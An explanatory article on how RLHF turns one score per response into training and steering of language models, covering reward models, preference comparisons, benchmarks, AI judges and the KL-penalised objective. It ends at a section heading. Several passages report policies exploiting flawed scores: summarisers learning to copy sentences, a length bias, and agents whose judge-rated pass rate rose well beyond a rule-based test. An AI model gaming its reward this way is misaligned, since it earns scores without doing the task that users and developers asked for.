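# Training and steering language models with one score per response

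## What is a score on a finished response?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of finished text. A person, or a program that predicts people's judgements, reads a complete response and gives it a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI named RLHF as the method behind ChatGPT when it launched the chatbot in 2022, and leading developers have used it extensively since. Developers can also use the score to steer a model as it writes, without retraining it. In both cases, the model makes dozens or thousands of separate choices to produce a response, but the response gets only one score, after the last choice.

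### Tokens, policies and probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text it has produced so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the procedure draws a special token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next moves is called a policy, and here the language model is the policy.

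Suppose someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" and the model replies "About eight minutes". Treat each word as one token and ignore the end marker. If the model gave "About" a probability of 0.5, then "eight" 0.2 with "About" in place, then "minutes" 0.9 after "About eight", the probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. In general, for a prompt x and a response y of n tokens,

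π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where π is the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, starts his definitions from this product. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum with one term per token. So the only way to make a response more likely is to change the probabilities of its tokens, and each of those depends on everything that came before. Had the model opened with "It", the likely continuation would have been "depends", and "eight" might never have come up.

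### Demonstrations and scores

A demonstration is a response that a person has written for the model to imitate. For the egg question, it might read "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one". At each position, training raises the probability of the word the person wrote, given the words before it, so this eleven-word response supplies eleven targets. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

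A score, by contrast, applies to text that the model wrote itself. The model answers "About eight minutes", a reader gives it three stars out of five, and there is no further training signal. The three stars do not show whether the problem was "About", "eight" or the missing remark about soft yolks. They also do not provide a better answer or a rating of any other answer. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible translations of twenty tokens, and the learner can test only one.

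That figure makes the task look harder than it is for a model that already writes well, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Back to Basics* that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so in practice it searches far fewer sequences. But scores are a poor way to teach a model from scratch. A model that strung tokens together at random would get the bottom score every time, and identical scores give training no basis for favoring one response over another. Developers therefore train the model on ordinary text and demonstrations first, and use scores once it sometimes writes good responses unaided.

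Scores have some advantages over demonstrations. During imitation, the model predicts each word from words that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, describe this mismatch, called exposure bias, as a weakness of the usual word-by-word training. Training on scores avoids it because the model wrote the text being scored. A demonstration also shows only one of many acceptable answers, whereas a score can reward any of them. Lambert adds that training on whole responses supplies negative examples, so it pushes the model away from bad responses as well as towards good ones.

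A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one, and most people who use a product will never write one. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), users of chatbots, summarisers and commercial translation systems can't realistically be expected to give more than a reaction to the single output they see.

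### State, action, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing choices whose results come later, which the egg question can illustrate. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, such as the question followed by "About". The action is the next token, here "eight". The action leads to exactly one new state, the same text with "eight" added. This is simpler than in robotics, where the same movement can have different results.

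A score of three stars is good on a prompt where the model usually earns two, but poor on one where it usually earns four. The baseline is the score to expect for the prompt, and a response's advantage is its score minus the baseline. Trainers can estimate the baseline in several ways. Kreutzer and colleagues used the running average of past scores in their 2017 experiments, while Ahmadian and colleagues sample several responses to one prompt and compare each response's score with the average score of the others.

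A value function extends the idea of an expected score to unfinished text. For any state, it gives the final score to expect if the model carries on from there. Say that responses to the egg question average 3.0 stars. Responses that begin with "About" average 3.2, and those that begin with "About eight" average 3.8. The model finishes the sentence and the reader gives it 4. The numbers, invented for illustration, look like this:

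| Text so far | Expected or actual score | Advantage of the latest token |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 3.0 | |
| About | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| About eight | 3.8 | +0.6 |
| About eight minutes | 4.0 (actual) | +0.2 |

A token's advantage is the change in expected score that it brings. The three token advantages add up to 1.0, which is the advantage of the whole response over its baseline of 3.0. Most of that 1.0 comes from "eight".

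The reader supplied only the final score, 4, so the values in the middle of the table, such as 3.2 and 3.8, have to be estimated. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the final score from each partial translation, then subtracted that prediction from the actual score. In the egg example, "eight" would get 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. This figure is noisier than the 0.6 in the table because it includes the effect of whatever came after "eight", but its average over all the ways the response might continue is 0.6.

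### One action or many

Researchers can describe the same training problem in two ways with this vocabulary, and much of the research on scores concerns which description a method uses.

In the bandit reading, the whole response is a single action. The prompt is the only state, and the episode ends once the model has responded and received its score. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that the name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where a player pulls one arm, sees what it pays and never learns what the others would have paid. Lambert describes the bandit setup as the usual arrangement in RLHF. Prompts come from a fixed collection, so the response does not determine the next prompt, and its only consequence is its score. A long conversation fits this description less well, because each reply affects what the user types next.

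In the token-by-token reading, every token is an action and every partial text is a state. The reward is zero at each step until the end marker, which receives the full score. In practice, the earlier rewards are not exactly zero, because most RLHF systems also apply a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. Ahmadian and colleagues describe how the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) applies a share of the deduction to each token but adds the quality score only at the end marker.

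Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would receive less than 1% of the score, even though it may have determined everything that followed. RLHF implementations therefore usually set the factor to one.

The two readings describe the same goal and differ only in how they treat the steps in between. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so a policy that maximises the expected score under one reading also maximises it under the other. The bandit reading assigns one advantage to the whole response, and every token receives that number. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* that training therefore treats all the words of a translation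 as if they had contributed equally to its quality. The token-by-token reading allows a value function to distinguish their contributions, provided its estimates are good. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when only the finished text receives a real reward, but later experiments cast some doubt on this claim.

### From translation to language models

Much of the early work came from machine translation. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a system using only scores for its own translations, without giving it correct ones. A year later, Kreutzer and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks. They used scores alone to adapt a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings to TED talks. This raised its score on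 BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation, by 5.89 points.

In those experiments, a program rather than a human scored each output by comparing it with a reference translation hidden from the learner. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated their ratings, but they deliberately made them worse with coarse scales, harsh or lenient raters and random disagreement. Noise as large as the variation they measured among real raters cut the improvement by about 30%. Even a score with only two possible values led to a gain of at least a point.

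Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, then turned to real raters, asking 16 university students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale. They trained a small network to predict the ratings, then used its predictions as the score while training a German-to-English translation model. BLEU on TED talks rose from 27.0 to 28.1. The experiments also allow a rough comparison of scores with demonstrations. Supervised training on about 153,000 reference translations could add up to 7 points, while an unlimited supply of clean, simulated scores added 5.5. Much of the gap between the students' ratings and full supervision therefore seems to come from having few ratings and predicting them imperfectly, and less of it from a score being only one number. The comparison is somewhat biased toward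 scores, though, because the simulated scores relied on reference translations, which real users would not supply.

In a parallel line of work, software agents playing Atari games learned from people's comparisons of stretches of their play. Lambert traces modern RLHF to these 2017 experiments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued a book passage for 24 tokens in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raised the predicted score under a KL penalty. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

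Summarisation worked less well. Models trained on 60,000 human judgements became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article but skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which would have trained the models to copy.

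### The three stages of RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues credit the 2019 work with the three-stage pipeline that became standard, and OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 is its best-known instance. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, about 10,000 for InstructGPT by Lambert's account, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Next they collect people's comparisons of responses, for 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and train a reward model to predict the score of a new response. Finally, the policy writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores each one. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses that beat the baseline, while the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. By 2026 leading developers had added many more rounds, including separate training of specialist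 models that they then merge into one. They had also added reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer without a model of human preferences, and this check also commonly gives one number for a finished response.

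## How do people's judgements become a single number?

In RLHF, a reward model usually produces the score, but the people who supply its training data rarely give scores. They read two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the best one. A statistical model from 1952 then turns thousands of these choices into numbers.

### Comparing instead of grading

Grades seem to be better data than comparisons. A grade from 1 to 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice between two responses can take only two. Grades also rank the responses, so they seem to contain all the information that comparisons would give.

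Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people. Some gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The others, chosen at random, saw the items in pairs and picked the larger one. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Five of the tasks came out like this:

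| Task | Error when comparing | Error when grading | Time to compare | Time to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "error" is how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks, which suggests that people do not compare two things by silently grading each one. But the accuracy advantage was smallest for taglines, probably the task most like judging a chatbot's reply. For text, speed and calibration are stronger arguments for comparisons than accuracy is.

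Calibration is a problem because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of expert aesthetic judgements, the average grade on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 for one expert to 3.65 for another. One expert gave the extreme grades, 1 or 5, 10% of the time, while another gave them 81% of the time. A 4 from one expert therefore meant something different from a 4 from another. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the group's consensus.

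A comparison carries less information than a grade. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that, for the same number of judgements, comparisons give better estimates only if they are sufficiently less noisy than grades. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

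P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. People choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of probabilities for the next token, the new layer outputs one number for the whole prompt and response. For each comparison, training minimises the loss

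loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points lower. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rater making the opposite choice. That probability is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the last, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 1 point higher, so choices that carry one bit each can produce scores on a continuous scale.

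Only the gaps have any meaning. Suppose a reward model gives "About eight minutes" a score of 1.5 and "It depends" a score of 0.5. Adding a constant c to both changes nothing, because

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B).

Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 still give a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored response. Since raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for an answer about eggs therefore does not mean that the poem is better. The constant also cancels in reinforcement learning if the trainer subtracts a baseline for each prompt. Multiplying the scores does change the prediction, because doubling them would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raise the 73% to 88%.

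### OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT

In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the raters' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers'. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this. They trained raters on examples, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the original text, each rater wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguous wording. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The project collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

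Even with this preparation, people often disagreed. On one subset of the data, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding labels that raters were unsure of made the reward model worse.

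The larger of the two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, could also judge summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on. It agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

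The team then trained policies on these scores. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the difference between training with feedback and training on demonstrations alone. The team lacked the resources to put the same effort into new, high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show which kind of data improves a model more for the same money.

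InstructGPT applied the method to prompts from OpenAI's customers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. But each response then appears in up to eight pairs, and a reward model trained on those pairs separately overfitted after one pass through the data. The researchers solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

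The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test whether the reward model had only learned the preferences of particular people, the researchers divided the raters into five groups and trained the model on four groups at a time. It predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters in the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

Disagreement between raters limits how high these accuracies can go. Each test label comes from one person, who may be in the minority, so even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be marked wrong on some pairs. If raters agree 73% of the time, this predictor would score between 73% and 84%. It would score 73% if raters were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair were equally contentious. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore either close to the limit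 or more than ten points below it.

Raters preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Part of these gains came from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which every InstructGPT model went through first, but reinforcement learning on the scores improved the models further.

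Ziegler and colleagues warned that if the same raters train and test a model, the test shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. But both groups came from the same recruitment companies, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

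### Reward model benchmarks

Accuracy figures from different projects are hard to compare because each project uses its own raters and prompts. Public benchmarks give every reward model the same test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is correct, and passes if that one gets the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

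The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favoring red over green.

Malik and colleagues tested trained reward models alongside AI judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to evaluate responses. Their table includes these results, in percent:

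| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, although it is small, with 8 billion parameters. No model in the table scored above 66.3% on precise instructions.

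Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being influenced by style. *Patterning in Practice*, a September 2026 paper on correcting biases in reward models, reproduces a comparison in which older reward models average between 65% and 72%. Three of them do worse than chance on the hardest pairs. The best Skywork model, trained with a set of 40 million comparisons, averages 96.0% and gets 93.5% on the hardest pairs. But high averages can hide other faults, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues in the case of social bias.

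### AI judges, rubrics and checkers

Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. AI judges are faster and cheaper, and like people, they seem to be better at comparing than grading. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 predicted people's emotional reactions to news posts. A scale built from five judges' comparisons matched the order of the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scoring did. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimates that an AI judge's comparisons are less than a quarter as noisy as its absolute scores. But when two responses were very close in quality, the judge picked the better one only 55.1% of the time.

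A judge can also give the probability that an answer is correct, and the policy can train on that number directly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of extracting this probability from the same underlying model, using 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. With the paper's own method, the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 0.074 on average, against 0.141 for the standard method. Judges vary a great deal, however. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports on agents that learned to operate computer programs from an AI judge's scores, while a separate rule-based test checked whether they had done the task. With one judge, the pass rate according to the judge rose 25.0 points more than the pass rate on the rule-based test. With two others, the excess was 4.2 and 2.9 points.

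A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge applies to a response, such as whether it meets a word limit or mentions a drug's side effects. Rubrics help most where the prompt makes explicit demands. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9% on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. On safety, the judge scored 72.4% and Skywork 96.7%. The learned rubrics barely raised the judge's average over three benchmarks, from 87.0% to 87.2%. Two other ways of generating rubrics lowered it to 78.5% and 68.1%, evidently because a poor list of criteria can override a judge's sound overall impression.

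An automatic checker is a program that tests a response against a rule, for example by comparing a final answer with the answer key or running code on test cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a checker needs no retraining as the policy improves, whereas a learned reward model does. But checkers can misread an answer's format, and code that passes every test case can still contain a bug.

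Someone also has to decide how a checker should score a partly correct response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a small model to write responses that met two constraints (one example of a constraint is starting with a verb). They compared giving half a point for each constraint met with giving one point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, half points could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing score taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. The all-or-nothing score depends on the model sometimes meeting both constraints by chance, and in some experiments it failed where half points worked.

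A high average score from a checker does not mean that a model is learning much, because the model may have been given easy problems. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares several ways of choosing mathematics problems for training. The selection with the lowest average score, 0.265, led to the best results on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Across all the training runs, the score reached in training had a correlation of −0.18 with later accuracy.

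### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it works when it only has to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from a range of standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response (best-of-n sampling). The reward models' average scores on the benchmark RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test performance of the responses they picked.

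The relationship is much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained a policy with PPO using 17 different reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all, because they came from a different line of models than the policy did. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

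Shang and colleagues found an even weaker link. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured how much the responses improved, using another reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and this improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

They also offer a partial explanation: accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some affect training more than others. A wrong score matters little if the policy almost never writes the response. A wrong score is also mostly harmless if it is below the policy's average, because training does not reinforce responses that score below average. Some mistakes even help. Suppose a policy often writes mediocre answers and occasionally excellent ones. Accurate scores will reinforce the mediocre answers as long as these are better than average, and the policy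 can get stuck on them because they are so common. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answers low scores steers the policy to the excellent ones. When the researchers stopped counting mistakes that were harmless according to their theory, the measure usually predicted training results better, but still not well.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges with similar results on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, by using each to train a copy of the same model. The scores rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests one copy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. This kind of failure appears only when a model optimises against the score. The paper argues that benchmarks miss it partly because they check which response a judge picks and ignore the judge's reasons.

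### What the single number leaves out

Human comparisons also omit the raters' reasons. InstructGPT's raters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only their rankings. A response could lose because of a false claim or its tone, and the reward model had to learn which from many other comparisons.

A single score also hides trade-offs between qualities. ArmoRM, a reward model described in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, predicts 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second component then weights them according to the prompt and combines them into one score. If a correct but curt response and a friendly but wrong one get the same total, a policy trained on that score gets no signal to prefer either. In ordinary comparisons, raters weigh the qualities themselves,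 guided by their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers really cared about those two. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those used to judge the result.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of responses. The worse response has an obvious spelling error in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns them the same large gap in score. Now suppose one language model fixes the medical error and another slightly improves the style of two other responses. The second wins more comparisons,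 though most people would rather have the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model people prefer overall, because the same comparisons are consistent with different preferences between models.

One suggestion is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on comparisons. The test favors the first model, which was trained on the same kind of data, but it shows that the amounts contain information that the comparisons lack. Some developers already record the strength of a preference in a simpler form. *Command A* (2025) reports that raters evaluating Cohere's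 model of the same name chose between "much better" and "slightly better". Cohere then counted both as plain wins, because the distinction did not change how the models ranked.

Finally, the score hides disagreement. A gap of zero between two responses can mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. In the second case, a policy that follows the score treats a divisive choice as if it did not matter. Separate reward models for different people or groups could avoid this, but they need data on who prefers what. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that following the average rater may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority, whose preferences might deserve more weight. But to save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so the data could not show where people disagreed.

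## How does one number change hundreds of token choices?

A reward model or checker gives a finished response one score. Training uses that score to change the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its token probabilities. The simplest method, REINFORCE, raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response, using the same multiplier for all of them. Later methods mostly change how the multiplier is calculated and how much one training step can change the model.

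### What training tries to maximise

Trainers want high scores, but they also want the policy to stay near the reference model. For a prompt x, they combine the two aims in one objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y, E is the average over the responses that the policy π writes, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale:

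KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

It is zero when the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. Both parts of the objective are averages over the same responses, so the trainer can subtract the penalty from each score and maximise the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

A response loses 0.69β from its score if the policy makes it twice as likely as the reference model does, and gains 0.69β if the policy makes it half as likely.

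Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in their 2019 experiments for three reasons. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them similar to the text on which the reward model learned to predict scores. In the style tasks, the researchers also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the scores were perfect and the policy could try every response. Researchers have seen partial versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. Korbak and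 colleagues argue that a range of probabilities is useful even in translation, where a user may need only the best output, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a model's single most probable output is often poor.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by e^(score/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

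π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. To see why this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to express the score in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

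The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Suppose that the reference model can give only three responses to a prompt, and that β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Probability × e^score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
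| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Dividing the fourth column by its total, 2.79, gives the last column. The average score rises from 0.70 to 1.35 and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. A policy that always gave response C would have an average score of 2 but a KL divergence of 1.61. Its objective would be 0.39, lower than the unchanged reference model's 0.70.

Response C would get a probability of 0.35 with β at 2 and 0.80 with β at 0.5. A gap of g between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e^(g/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the constant that comparisons leave undetermined has no effect on the best policy, because only the gaps between scores matter. The paper also uses the rearranged formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

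In practice β is often far below 1. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and used a β of 0.1 for news summaries. If training reached the optimum, it would multiply the odds of one response over another that scored one standard deviation lower by about 22,000. Training may not get that far. In a test with a known score, their policy was still well short of the optimum after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same β could also end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments the researchers set a target KL divergence and had a program adjust β by up to 2% at each update to reach it.

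Nobody can calculate the best policy directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy's average score by sampling many short continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(score/β). This took too much computation at large KL divergences, where the reference model almost never writes the best responses.

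Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs using evidence. The reference model supplies the initial beliefs, and e^(score/β) acts as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same as the one behind variational inference, a common way to approximate such revised beliefs. This interpretation separates two ways RLHF can fail, since the scores can define the wrong target or training can miss it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem, because maximising reward without the KL penalty ruins the model, while methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. But they admit that their interpretation helps little with practical choices such as the size of β.

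### From a score to an update

Training approaches the target in small steps. Each step needs a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. A tiny change in the weights alters the probability of drawing "eight", but it does not turn "eight" into a slightly different word with a slightly different score. The gradient therefore can't be computed by differentiating the score through the sampled text.

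The policy gradient avoids this problem by working with the probabilities of responses. Write θ for the weights and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. For one prompt, the average score is

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The score of a given text does not change with the weights, so only the probability needs a gradient:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x).

This sum is too long to calculate. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

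∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)].

The sum is now an average over responses that the policy writes, and the trainer can estimate it from a few samples. Finally, the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y₁ | x) + R(y) ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + R(y) ∇log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Each term is the direction that makes one token more likely in its context, multiplied by the same number, R(y). The KL penalty makes R(y) depend slightly on the weights, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.

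This estimator is called REINFORCE, an acronym that refers to its three factors: a step size, the score minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability.

The same multiplier changes some tokens more than others. A language model gives each possible token a raw number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. In the reply "About eight minutes", the three words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. With a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.1 applied to the logits, the logit for "About" rises by 0.05, "eight" by 0.08 and "minutes" by only 0.01, because its probability was already high. Real training adjusts weights that all positions share, so an update to "eight" also affects many words in other contexts.

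### Why trainers subtract a baseline

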